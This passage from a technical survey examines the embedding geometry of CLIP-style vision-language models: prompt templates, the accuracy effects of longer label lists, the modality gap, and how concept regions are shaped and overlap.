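A phrase that appears in every prompt can help only by changing the differences between label embeddings. If adding "A photo of a" moved every text embedding by the same vector, all classifications would stay the same, apart from the effect of rescaling. The template improves ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, so it must move some labels differently from others. In a list of dog breeds, "boxer" alone could also refer to an athlete, so adding "a type of pet" should move it more than it moves "poodle", which is unambiguous. Every boundary of the boxer cell then moves as well, including its boundaries with labels whose own embeddings barely changed.

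Averaging over many prompts makes a label's centre depend less on the wording of any one prompt. Each prompt's embedding can be written as the sum of a part that depends on the label, a part that depends on the template and a remainder specific to the combination. If every label uses the same templates, the average template part is the same for all labels, so it cancels when one label's centre is subtracted from another's. Averaging also partly cancels the remainders.

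The benefit of using many prompt templates varies between models. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, classified the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch using the single prompt "a photo of a {label}." instead of the usual 80 templates. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.1% for a CLIP model and from 56.1% to 54.8% for an OpenCLIP model of the same size. For a SigLIP model, which they had been using with one standard prompt rather than 80 templates, accuracy went from 66.3% to 66.6%.

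*Language as a Label* (2025) reports that SigLIP was more sensitive to wording than OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2 when classifying everyday postures, with flatter scores and smaller gaps between the best and second-best labels. SigLIP does not seem to produce flatter scores in general. On ImageNet, Sharma and Dutta found that OpenAI's CLIP had the flattest probabilities, while OpenCLIP and SigLIP were about equally sharp once SigLIP's scores had gone through a softmax.

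CuPL averages over descriptions instead of templates. It uses a language model to describe what each class looks like, then averages an image's cosines with those descriptions. Ali, Silva and colleagues (2025) compared CuPL with ordinary prompts on 13 datasets in *Towards Fine-Grained Adaptation of CLIP via a Self-Trained Alignment Score*. The descriptions raised mean accuracy from 64.95% to 66.51%. They helped most with textures, where accuracy rose from 44.63% to 50.11%, but lowered it from 51.76% to 49.71% on a dataset of bird species and from 64.70% to 59.80% on one of aerial photographs. More detailed descriptions can evidently move a class's centre away from its images as well as towards them.

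Averaging an image's cosines with a class's descriptions gives the same result as taking the image's dot product with the average of the description embeddings, without rescaling that average to length 1. An average of unit vectors is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions. Suppose one class has similar descriptions whose average has length 0.9, and another has varied descriptions whose average has length 0.8. An image with a cosine of 0.30 to both averages scores 0.27 for the first class and 0.24 for the second. At a scale of 100, that gives the first class odds of 20 to 1, only because its descriptions are more alike. The cells are still convex, but the boundary no longer lies midway between the directions of the two averages, and a cell might not contain the direction of its own average. Rescaling the averages removes this effect.

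### What happens when the list grows

Adding a label can only shrink the existing cells or leave them unchanged, since an image stays in its cell only if it matches that cell's label better than the new one. If all the test images belong to labels on the original list, an image in a wrong cell may move to the new label's cell but not to the correct one, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Experiments are needed to measure how much it falls, and for which labels.

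Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how adding labels affects accuracy on CIFAR100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They sorted the classes into 20 groups of five, such as insects (bee, beetle, butterfly, caterpillar and cockroach). They first classified the pictures in a group using only its own five labels, then classified the same pictures again as they added the labels of the other 19 groups, one group at a time and in many random orders. For insects, the accuracy of a CLIP model fell from 81.2% with five labels to 57.0% with all 100.

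Averaged over the stages of expansion, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for medium-sized mammals, such as foxes and skunks, but by only about half a point for flowers. The average drop over all groups was 9 points. On two sets of ImageNet classes it was about 3 points, so the CIFAR100 figure doesn't hold for every dataset.

Many images in these tests lie close to a boundary. Ren and colleagues calculated each image's margin, which is its cosine with the correct label minus its highest cosine with a wrong one. The median was 0.005. At a scale of 100, this margin gives the correct label odds of only 1.6 to 1 over the closest wrong label, so a new label that scores just slightly higher than that wrong label can change the prediction.

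They also searched a large dictionary for the three nouns that would most reduce accuracy on CIFAR10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" to the labels lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. Equidae is the family that includes horses, one of the ten classes. "Automobile insurance" is a likely text for a picture of a car, and "bitmap" suits almost any picture that is only 32 pixels wide. A text can have a high PMI without naming the main object, as "groomer" did for the poodle.

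Some of these losses come from correct answers that are scored as wrong. When Ren and colleagues merged the labels of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, the accuracy of three CLIP models fell by 28 to 31 points. The combined list contains both "cat" and "tiger cat", and a model that gives the more specific name to a picture from CIFAR10 may be right but marked wrong. Merging three datasets of flowers, pets and cars lowered the same models' accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. Adding nearly 200 car names has almost no effect on the accuracy on flowers, because none of them scores highest for a picture of a flower. How much a longer list lowers accuracy depends mainly on how many of the new labels compete closely with the correct one.

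Adding a single similar label to the list can sharply reduce accuracy. In another of OpenAI's early tests, CLIP matched images from surveillance cameras with captions from a list of at least six and was right 91.8% of the time. The researchers then added a caption that was nearly correct, such as one that described a red car instead of a white one. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption in 40.7% of cases.

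Ren and colleagues conclude that the label texts lie too close together and that models should spread them out, but their comparison supports this only partly. SLIP, a variant of CLIP with an extra training objective for images, spreads its texts much more evenly than CLIP, yet it lost 13.5 points on CIFAR100 while a CLIP model of the same size lost 7.7. SLIP also had less training data, which may explain the difference. In a more direct test, they moved the centres within one model by mixing each label's embedding with the average of 100 related captions, giving the captions a weight of a quarter. The median margin doubled to 0.01, but accuracy rose by only about one point on average.

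Sharma and Dutta ran a related test in 2026 on CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They started with 250 ImageNet labels and added the other 750, using only images that belonged to the first 250. They let the classifier return a set of labels, rather than just the top one, and chose a cut-off so that the set contained the correct label 90% of the time. One method included every label whose probability exceeded a fixed cut-off. After the expansion, its sets contained the correct label only 78% to 80% of the time, because the new labels take a share of the total probability and can push the correct label below the cut-off even when it still ranks first.

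The other method selected labels from most to least probable until their probabilities added up to a chosen total. Its success rate fell by at most 3.7 points. Only labels that rank above the correct one affect this method, and most of the 750 new labels ranked below it. These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracies from 2022, but they fit the same pattern. Most additions to a list don't change the order of the top labels, but the probability of each label depends on all the others on the list.

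## Why do images and texts lie apart?

In CLIP, a photograph of a dog is usually closer to a photograph of a car than to the words "a dog", even though contrastive training pulls each image towards its own caption. The dog photograph and the words are typically about 70 degrees apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that image and text embeddings occupy completely separate parts of the sphere. They called this separation the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as images or text.

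### Two narrow cones

Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 everyday photographs and their human-written captions from the COCO dataset. The average cosine was 0.47 between two randomly chosen images and 0.51 between two randomly chosen captions. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. The squared length of a set's average is nearly equal to the average cosine within the set, so we can calculate the average cosine c between an image and a randomly chosen caption: 0.82² = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2c, or c ≈ 0.15. For images with their own captions, *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average COCO score of 30.48, which is a cosine of about 0.30 after dividing by CLIP's scale of 100.

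| Pair | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two captions | 0.51 | 59° |
| Two images | 0.47 | 62° |
| An image and its own caption | 0.30 | 72° |
| An image and a random caption | 0.15 | 81° |

Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the image embeddings and the text embeddings each fill only a tiny part of the sphere. Even the least similar pair of images had a positive cosine. Liang and colleagues describe each set as a narrow cone and call the crowding the cone effect.

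The image and text cones don't overlap. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) separated COCO images from captions without error using only two of an embedding's 512 coordinates. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction perfectly separates images from texts in each of several CLIP and SigLIP models. A mixed collection of images and texts varies most along this direction, which is nearly parallel to the line between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

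### Cones before training

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its outputs have no negative coordinates, so no two can point in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues proved that random layers with ReLU usually raise the cosine between two vectors. For example, two perpendicular vectors have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide layer of this kind, and 0.49 after two. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine between two images was 0.99.

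They also started the same network with 25 different sets of random weights and gave every copy the same data. Each copy produced a different cone. CLIP's two encoders start with different weights too, so a gap exists before training begins.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* explains how training can preserve this gap. When two tight clusters start far apart, early training flattens each cluster along the direction between them. All images then have nearly the same coordinate in that direction, and so do all texts. That coordinate adds the same amount to every image-text score, so it cancels in the softmax and the loss no longer pushes the clusters together.

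But a gap also forms when training starts with almost none. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model on COCO from an ordinary initialization and another after rotating the text embeddings to lie on top of the image embeddings. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second, so the initial cones can't be the only cause.

### Temperature and slow closing

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, analysed a simplified model in which every image embedding has the same extra coordinate γ and every text embedding has −γ. The other coordinates shrink to keep the length at 1. If the unit vectors h_i and g_k give the directions of these other coordinates for image i and text k, the cosine is

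(1 − γ²) h_i·g_k − γ²

The last term is the same for every pair and cancels in the softmax. The probabilities then depend on h_i·g_k multiplied by (1 − γ²)/τ, so widening the gap has the same effect as raising the temperature. For a gap of 2γ = 0.82, 1 − γ² is 0.83, which is equivalent to raising τ from 0.010 to 0.012.

Early in training, many images are closer to a wrong caption than to their own. A sharper softmax would increase the loss on these images, so training widens the gap between images and texts. Yaras and colleagues started CLIP from 100 random initialisations, and the gap grew during the first ten steps in every run.

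Once the model matches most pairs correctly, a sharper softmax lowers the loss. Training can sharpen it by closing the gap between images and texts or by lowering the temperature τ, and τ falls much faster than the gap closes. The loss soon becomes so small that little gradient remains to close the gap. Yaras and colleagues proved that if the similarity of every true pair stays above that of its mismatched pairs by a fixed margin, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/(log t)² with training time t. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would shrink the gap only fourfold. A CLIP model trained on 2,048 COCO pairs followed this curve closely.

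Fixing the temperature (τ) at a high value removed most of the gap. In models that Yaras and colleagues trained on COCO, the gap was 0.294 with a learned temperature, 0.122 with τ fixed at 0.04, and 0.019 with τ fixed at 0.1. Liang and colleagues found the same trend when they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures.

However, the theorem's assumptions don't fully hold for the original CLIP, because Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100 and some captions from the web match another image at least as well as their own.

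### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) argues that incomplete captions are the main cause. A caption usually names one or two objects and omits most of the picture. The image alone doesn't determine which details the caption will mention, so the image encoder can't place the image exactly where the caption will be. Training can still lower the loss by moving images away from captions that don't match. Because the loss compares images only with texts, this tends to push the two modalities apart.

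To test whether incomplete captions contribute to the gap between images and texts, Schrodi and colleagues made pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, including colour, size and thickness. They trained separate models with captions that always named the digit and mentioned between one and five of the attributes. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with all five attributes, training closed even a large initial gap. They then trained three models on about nine million web images, one with whole captions, one with half captions and one with quarter captions. The model trained with whole captions had the smallest gap.

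*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training, because a gap remained in an idealised experiment without the usual causes. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two image encoders that had identical starting weights and received identical pictures. The distance between the encoders' average embeddings grew from 0 to only 0.058. When they cropped one encoder's picture half the time, so that the encoders often received different information, the distance reached 0.265. Contrastive training can therefore produce a small gap by itself, but missing information makes it several times larger.

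Missing information in captions and the softmax temperature are closely related causes of the gap. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on whole captions and continued training it on quarters of captions, which are harder to match to the right image. The softmax became flatter, as it should when matches are less certain. The gap widened much more when they froze the temperature than when the temperature could change. This fits the formula from Yaras and colleagues, in which a wider gap and a higher temperature both flatten the softmax. Some gap is present before training because images and texts start in separate cones.

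*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) proposes changing the loss to also compare images with other images and texts with other texts. SigLIP 2 is a partial test of this, because its training includes an extra objective for pairs of images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that image-image and image-text cosines differ by nearly the same amount in SigLIP 2 as in the original SigLIP, so an objective for images alone evidently doesn't close the gap.

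### Two off-centre ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa examined the shape of each set in more detail, using COCO and a CLIP model whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. They studied the embeddings before the model rescales them to length 1.

They first subtracted the average image embedding, m, from every image embedding. The resulting vectors had an average length of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so the images lie in a thin shell around m, with none near m. Such shells are common in high dimensions. Random points with 512 independent coordinates also form one, so the shell alone reveals little about what CLIP has learned.

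Some coordinates vary much more than others, which stretches the shell from a sphere into an ellipsoid. Correlations between coordinates tilt the ellipsoid relative to the axes. The text embeddings form a second ellipsoid around their own average.

Neither ellipsoid is centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the centre is 0.94 times the ellipsoid's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for texts. This offset accounts for the cones. Take two images m + a and m + b, where a and b have length r and are perpendicular, as two random directions in 512 dimensions nearly are. Their cosine is

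|m|² / (|m|² + r²)

For |m| = 0.94r this gives 0.47, and for |m| = 1.03r it gives 0.51. These match the averages Liang and colleagues measured for images and captions.

Levi and Gilboa measure how typical an image is by its conformity, which they define as its average cosine similarity to the other images in a dataset. They define the conformity of a caption in the same way. Images with high conformity show scenes that could be anywhere, while those with low conformity often show a distinctive person or object. A caption about some food on a plate has higher conformity than one about a vintage yellow refrigerator.

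An item's conformity is almost perfectly correlated with its cosine to the average embedding (0.9998 for both images and captions). This is nearly true by definition for vectors of length 1, since the average of an item's cosines is its dot product with the average embedding. The correlation confirms that typical items lie near the average direction, but it can't show that these items are the most common in the training data. Levi and Gilboa rely on examples and an argument about false negatives for that claim.

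A generic caption suits many images in a batch, so its best scores are fairly even. An embedding near the average direction consists mostly of what it shares with other embeddings in its modality, so its scores tend to vary less across candidates. Levi and Gilboa call this semantic blur. If the shell were centred on the origin, it would have no average direction for ambiguous items to move towards.

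Blurring the differences between caption scores can lower the loss. If an image's true caption scores 3 below a single rival, the image's loss is log(1 + e³), or 3.05, and halving the difference reduces it to 1.70. If the true caption instead leads by 3, halving the difference raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.20. In a batch made up of these two cases, halving the differences lowers the total loss if the wrong caption is ahead for more than about one image in ten.

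Levi and Gilboa tested the argument by moving the image ellipsoid towards the origin and away from it. As it moved towards the origin, the loss fell for correctly matched pairs and rose for mismatched ones. The total loss was lowest near the ellipsoid's original position. This fits their account, but training had adjusted the rest of the model to that position, so the loss might have been lowest there even if something else caused the offset.

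A single off-centre ellipsoid for both modalities would also allow blur. Levi and Gilboa suggest that CLIP has two because an image and its caption can differ in how typical they are. In one COCO pair, an unusual photograph has a generic caption about three soldiers standing together. If the two shared an embedding, that embedding couldn't be both far from the average and near it. Levi and Gilboa report that the distributions of conformity, their measure of typicality, are most similar for images and captions when the image ellipsoid is near its original position. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because it compares whole datasets and not individual pairs.

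### What the gap means for concept regions

The text embedding for "dog" lies outside the region that dog photographs occupy, in the cone of text embeddings. In COCO, an image has an average cosine of about 0.69 (the square root of 0.47) with the direction of the average image, but only about 0.30 with its own caption. A dog photograph is therefore typically closer to the average of all photographs than to the words "a dog".

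This also limits what a spherical cap around a text embedding can represent. To include about half of the matching images, the cap needs a cosine threshold of around 0.3. At that threshold it also includes most other texts, since two unrelated captions have an average cosine of 0.51, so a cap around "dog" can work as a region only if the collection contains just images.

Zero-shot classification still works because whatever the label embeddings have in common adds the same amount to every label's score, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. The dog cell, the region where the dog label scores highest, extends from the text cone into the image cone, so dog photographs can fall inside it without being near the text.

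What the images have in common doesn't cancel. It gives some labels a fixed advantage over others, whatever a particular image shows.

The gap has also raised doubts about comparing images with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes that two texts at the same distance r from an image can be anywhere from 0 to 2r apart, and the loss doesn't determine how far apart they are. The same holds for two images equally far from a text. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* argues that this does little harm in practice, because methods designed to avoid image-image comparisons don't outperform simple classifiers trained on the image embeddings. The question matters here because measuring occupied regions depends on comparing images.

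### Moving the averages together

The simplest way to reduce the gap is to shift all images and all texts towards each other. Liang and colleagues tried shifts of different sizes on five classification tasks. With the best shift for each task, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images and by less than one percentage point on the other four tasks. The best shift widened the gap on three tasks and narrowed it on two, so these gains don't show that a smaller gap is better.

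Shifting text vectors towards image vectors can greatly increase their cosines without improving classification. For each of many words, such as "green", Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of phrases containing the word and computed a matching vector from images. Shifting the word vectors by the gap raised their average cosine with the image vectors from 0.39 to 0.86 in one test, but accuracy at recognising attributes stayed at 19.7%.

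Sharma and Saxena compared four ways of reducing the gap after training. The table shows the average changes for CLIP and SigLIP models. Retrieval means finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption. In mixed search, images and texts are in one collection, and the correct answer to a text query is an image, and vice versa. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

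| Change to the embeddings | Classification accuracy | Retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed search (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Remove the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Remove the gap direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

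Mixed search hardly works with the original embeddings, so it improved in every case. In a larger set of tests, the original embeddings had an NDCG@10 of 0.0002 because items of the query's own modality nearly always ranked first. Subtracting the full averages raised it to 0.242.

In classification, subtracting the average position along the gap direction changes the fixed advantages that some labels have over others. This changed 27% of predictions, turning 7.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Subtracting the full average removes those advantages, which may be why accuracy rose.

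Moving the text embeddings only at right angles to the differences between them leaves accuracy unchanged. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* narrowed the gap this way and found that predictions became more stable under noise in the text embeddings and when embeddings were stored at low precision. Narrowing the gap helps because a small error in a text embedding tilts the boundary between two labels, and the tilt moves the boundary further at points far from the texts.

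Reducing the gap during training has different effects from reducing it afterward, because the encoders can adapt. Among the models that Yaras and colleagues trained, those with smaller gaps were better at retrieval but not clearly better or worse at zero-shot classification. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 existing models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better overall, though performance was more strongly related to model size and embedding size. Among models trained on the same data, those with smaller gaps usually performed better, but few of these correlations were statistically significant.

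Even when the averages coincide, the two sets don't fully merge. After subtracting the full averages, Sharma and Saxena could still distinguish images from texts in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also found that shifting the averages left the two distributions apart. In that study, removing components that are active for only one modality merged the distributions with little effect on retrieval.

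## What shape are concept regions, and how much do they overlap?

Photographs that show a dog occupy a smaller region within the cone of image embeddings, which is the occupied region for "dog". The centre of such a region is easy to locate but its edge is not, and measurements of overlap depend heavily on where the edge is drawn.

### Fitting a capsule around a concept

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, enclose each concept's images in a simple shape that they call a capsule. It is a cone around a central direction, cut off at a minimum and a maximum vector length. To find the central direction, or axis, they rescale the image vectors to length 1, average them and rescale the average. The width of the cone, or span, is the largest cosine distance between the axis a and any of the images x_i:

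s = max_i (1 − cos(x_i, a))

The shortest and longest image vectors set the two length limits. Lengths matter because the capsules describe vectors in each layer of the image encoder, before CLIP rescales its output to length 1. On the unit sphere, a capsule would be a spherical cap centred on the average image instead of a text.

The concepts came from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people drew boxes around things and named them. A photograph counted as an example of "dog" if a box named "dog" covered at least 1% of it. For each of 1,000 concepts, Tang and colleagues took the 100 photographs in which its box filled the largest share. They fitted the capsule to 50 of these and tested it on the other 50.

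Coverage is the share of the 50 test photographs that fall inside the capsule. The separation score, which Tang and colleagues call disentanglement, compares this share, ρ⁺, with the share ρ⁻ of photographs without the concept that also fall inside:

separation = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

A separation score of 0.5 means the capsule contains equal shares of the photographs with and without the concept, and 1 means it contains only photographs of the concept. The smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, had an average coverage of 0.941 and separation of 0.551. The larger ViT-L/14 had the same coverage and a separation of 0.533. Putting these averages into the formula gives a ρ⁻ of roughly 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.82 for the larger one. A typical capsule therefore contains 94% of new photographs of its concept, but also around four fifths of the photographs without it.

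The method can detect separation where it exists. In a small language model, capsules fitted to occurrences of particular words scored 0.786.

### Why the coverage is high

The high coverage reveals almost nothing about the shape of a region, because the fitting method nearly guarantees it. Take the 50 fitting images and one new image of the same concept. If the axis were fixed in advance, each of the 51 would be equally likely to lie furthest from it, so the new image would fall outside the cone with a probability of 1/51. It would also have a 1/51 chance of being the longest vector and a 1/51 chance of being the shortest. Expected coverage is therefore at least 1 − 3/51, or 0.941, whatever shape the region has. The same reasoning closely predicts the coverage that Tang and colleagues measured in ViT-B/32 with other sample sizes:

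| Fitting images | Predicted coverage, 1 − 3/(m + 1) | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| m = 25 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| m = 50 | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| m = 100 | 0.970 | 0.972 |

Shapes with more limits cover fewer new examples. Tang and colleagues also tried a box with a minimum and maximum for every coordinate, and it covered only 1.2% of new examples on average.

### How much of the overlap is real?

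The separation score is more informative than coverage, but it depends on a boundary set by the most unusual image. In ViT-B/32, the average span grew from 0.146 with 25 images used for fitting to 0.175 with 100, because larger samples contain more unusual images. The axis was much more stable, with two axes fitted to separate sets of 100 images of the same concept only about 4 degrees apart. For comparison, a span of 0.175 corresponds to an angle of 34 degrees.

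To reduce the influence of outliers, Tang and colleagues tightened the limits. Setting the span at the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum shrank it by 17% to 29%, depending on the type of concept. With the limits at 80%, the separation score for visual concepts rose by only 0.061, while coverage fell by about 0.33. If ViT-B/32 changed by these average amounts, its capsules would contain about 61% of the photographs with the concept and 39% of those without it. Outliers evidently inflate the regions, but a lot of overlap remains without them.

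The averages also combine all the layers of the encoder (13 in ViT-B/32 and 25 in ViT-L/14), but only the last layer feeds directly into the embedding that CLIP compares with text. Tang and colleagues found that separation rose markedly towards the final layers in several image encoders, so CLIP's final embedding may separate concepts much better than the average of 0.551. For example, ten layers at 0.50 and three at 0.72 would average 0.551. Even at 0.72, though, a capsule with 94% coverage would contain about 37% of the photographs without the concept.

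The choice of photographs also affects the result. The median box in the Visual Genome sample covers 30% of its picture, so most of a typical photograph shows something other than the named concept. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reached a very different conclusion using CIFAR-100, whose small pictures each belong to one class. It describes images of one concept as occupying "compact, well-separated regions", because pictures of the same class had high cosine similarities with each other and with the class's text.

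These findings may be compatible, since most images of a concept can lie close together while a few lie far out among images of other things. A histogram of similarities mainly reflects the clustered images, while a capsule that must enclose every fitting image mainly reflects the outlying ones.

A region can also have gaps that its capsule doesn't show. For the concept "stripes" in layer 12 of ViT-B/32, Tang and colleagues counted how many images lay within each distance of the axis. As the distance increased, the count rose steeply, levelled off, then rose steeply again. The images therefore form one group near the axis and another further away, with few in between, but the span of 0.655 describes only the region's outer edge.

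Vector length does little to separate concepts. Averaged over all image and text concepts, a cone with no length limits scored 0.578, compared with 0.583 for the full capsule and 0.514 for length limits alone. CLIP therefore probably loses little information about concepts when it rescales its embeddings to length 1.

### Regions during training

Tang and colleagues also trained a CLIP model from scratch on COCO and two larger sets of captioned web images, and fitted capsules at six points during training. Between epoch 10 and the end of training, the average span in the last block of the image encoder fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, which means the angle between the axis and the furthest image shrank from about 67 to 44 degrees. Capsules in blocks 2 to 8 became wider over the same period.

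Narrower regions don't necessarily overlap less. If all images moved closer together, every capsule would shrink but could still contain the same share of photographs without its concept. This may explain some of the contraction, because training affected the concepts in similar ways. The capsules narrowed across the whole set of concepts, and the axes that rotated least over the five tracked blocks rotated only about 20% less in total than those that rotated most. Separation scores for each stage of training would show whether the concepts also moved apart.

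### Modelling dense areas of the sphere

A capsule treats every point inside it alike. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, instead estimate how densely embeddings fill each part of the sphere. Their model combines many von Mises-Fisher distributions, which are the counterpart on a sphere of the familiar bell curve. The density of one such distribution at a unit vector u is

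f(u) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·u)

Here μ is the unit vector at the centre, κ is the concentration, and the constant C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. Density depends only on the cosine with the centre, so all points above a given density form a spherical cap. When κ is zero, the distribution is uniform over the sphere. When κ is 500, raising the cosine by 0.01 makes the density about 150 times higher.

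In high dimensions, even a large κ describes a broad region. By the approximation Yu and colleagues use, a κ of about 512 in 768 dimensions corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.5 with the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but so little of the sphere's surface lies near it that almost all points are about 60 degrees away. The centre of a region therefore needn't resemble any actual image.

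The full model adds K of these distributions, called components, and weights each by its share π_k of the embeddings:

p(u) = Σ_k π_k f(u; μ_k, κ_k)

Before fitting the model, Yu and colleagues whiten the embeddings. If m is the average embedding and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, whitening replaces each embedding z with

S^(−1/2) (z − m)

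Whitened embeddings have an average of zero and the same variance in every direction. Whitening moves Levi and Gilboa's off-centre ellipsoid to the origin and makes it round. Yu and colleagues whiten image and text embeddings separately, using averages and covariances from about 5,000 COCO examples, then rescale the results to length 1.

They argue that without whitening, the components would line up with the directions of greatest variance instead of with kinds of content. This is plausible, since those directions can dominate cosine similarity, but they don't test it by comparing results with and without whitening. Whitening also changes the shape of regions. A round cap in the whitened space generally corresponds to a stretched region in the original space, where CLIP compares images with texts.

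Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between two steps. The first uses the current settings to calculate the probability that each embedding belongs to each component. The second uses these probabilities as weights to update the components. Each centre moves to the weighted average direction of the embeddings, and each share becomes the component's average probability. The length of the weighted average determines κ, because an average of unit vectors is longer when they point in similar directions. The procedure needs no concept labels, and Yu and colleagues describe each component afterwards by its most frequent keywords.

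### Testing the mixture on rare concepts

Yu and colleagues tested whether the estimated density could distinguish COCO photographs from photographs of other kinds of object in the OpenImages dataset. They set the threshold low enough to accept 95% of the COCO photographs, then measured the share of the OpenImages photographs it also accepted, which is the false-positive rate at 95% recall.

The main comparison was with W-CLIP, which also whitens the embeddings but models them with a single Gaussian, so density falls with distance from the average embedding. The mixture was also compared with NegLabel, which detects unfamiliar images by comparing them with additional label texts.

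| Method | False positives, all COCO | False positives, rare concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian (W-CLIP) | 67.76% | 75.05% |
| NegLabel | 56.48% | 38.77% |
| Von Mises-Fisher mixture | 48.00% | 33.48% |

The large improvement on rare concepts is consistent with the idea that images cluster in many separate areas. A single Gaussian gives a rare concept a low density because the concept is far from the average, but a mixture can include a separate component for it. Similarly, for captions, the single Gaussian gave common concepts a higher density than rare ones in 78% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the mixture, where 50% would mean no bias toward common concepts.

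The size of the improvement is less certain. Yu and colleagues used COCO's validation images both to estimate the density and to evaluate it on rare concepts, which favours a flexible model. If they used 500 components, as they did in another experiment, the 5,000 images would average ten per component, few enough for some components to fit individual pictures closely. The gains also varied between models. For rare concepts, the false-positive rate fell from 92.12% to 80.02% in CoCa, but only from 46.65% to 45.57% in BLIP-2.

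In the test on all of COCO, even the mixture accepts nearly half of the outside photographs with CLIP embeddings, but only about a quarter with BLIP-2 embeddings. Because the test compares one dataset with another, it doesn't directly measure how much the regions for two COCO concepts overlap.

The components don't match single concepts very well. The keywords of one are "laptop, computer, table, people, man", and those of another are "umbrella, woman, people", which describe scenes more than objects. A single concept can also be split across components. For example, a photograph of a skateboarder was assigned 67% to a component with the keywords "skateboard, man, ramp" and 33% to one with "skateboard, riding, man".

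There is no clear best number of components either. Yu and colleagues used ten keywords per component and scored how well the keywords matched each image's captions. The score stayed between 0.670 and 0.673 as they varied the number of components from 70 to 1,000. A mixture is therefore useful for describing where images are dense, but it doesn't divide the sphere into a natural set of concepts.

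### Are the regions convex?

Tětková and colleagues developed two tests for neural networks based on Gärdenfors's hypothesis that natural concepts form convex regions. To test Euclidean convexity, they take two inputs that the model assigns to the same class and mark ten equally spaced points on the straight line between their vectors in some layer. They then pass each point through the rest of the network and count how many are assigned to that class.

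The graph convexity test links every input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate points on the path that belong to the class. Because the path runs from input to input, it follows the areas where there is data. A class made of two separate clusters may pass the Euclidean test if no other class is predicted between them, yet fail the graph test if the path runs through other classes. A curved region can fail the Euclidean test but pass the graph test.

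For everyday images, they tested data2vec, which learns from partly hidden pictures without captions. They also tested models for text, speech, human movement and medical images, but not CLIP. In every case the scores were well above those for random labels, and training a model further on the classes generally raised its scores.

For the main tests, Tětková and colleagues grouped pictures by the class the model predicted, rather than by what the pictures show. To get predictions from data2vec before further training, they added a linear classifier, which was right for 46.8% of ImageNet pictures. The data2vec regions are therefore closer to label cells than to occupied regions. In the last layer, they are always perfectly Euclidean-convex, for the same reason that label cells are. The classifier alone doesn't determine the scores from earlier layers or the graph scores.

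Jensen (2025) reports in *Peeking inside AI brains* that a concept's convexity before further training can predict how well the model learns it afterwards. In the 2023 version of the study, the correlation with later accuracy was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Either measure alone would account for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes, so the prediction is weak.

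A later study, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem with predicted labels by using categories defined by people. It measured graph convexity for 27 broad object categories, with 100 images each, in two sizes each of ViT, BEiT and data2vec, but again not CLIP. Random labels would score about 4%. In the last layer, the scores ranged from 20% to 59% before the models were trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and from 65% to 73% afterwards.

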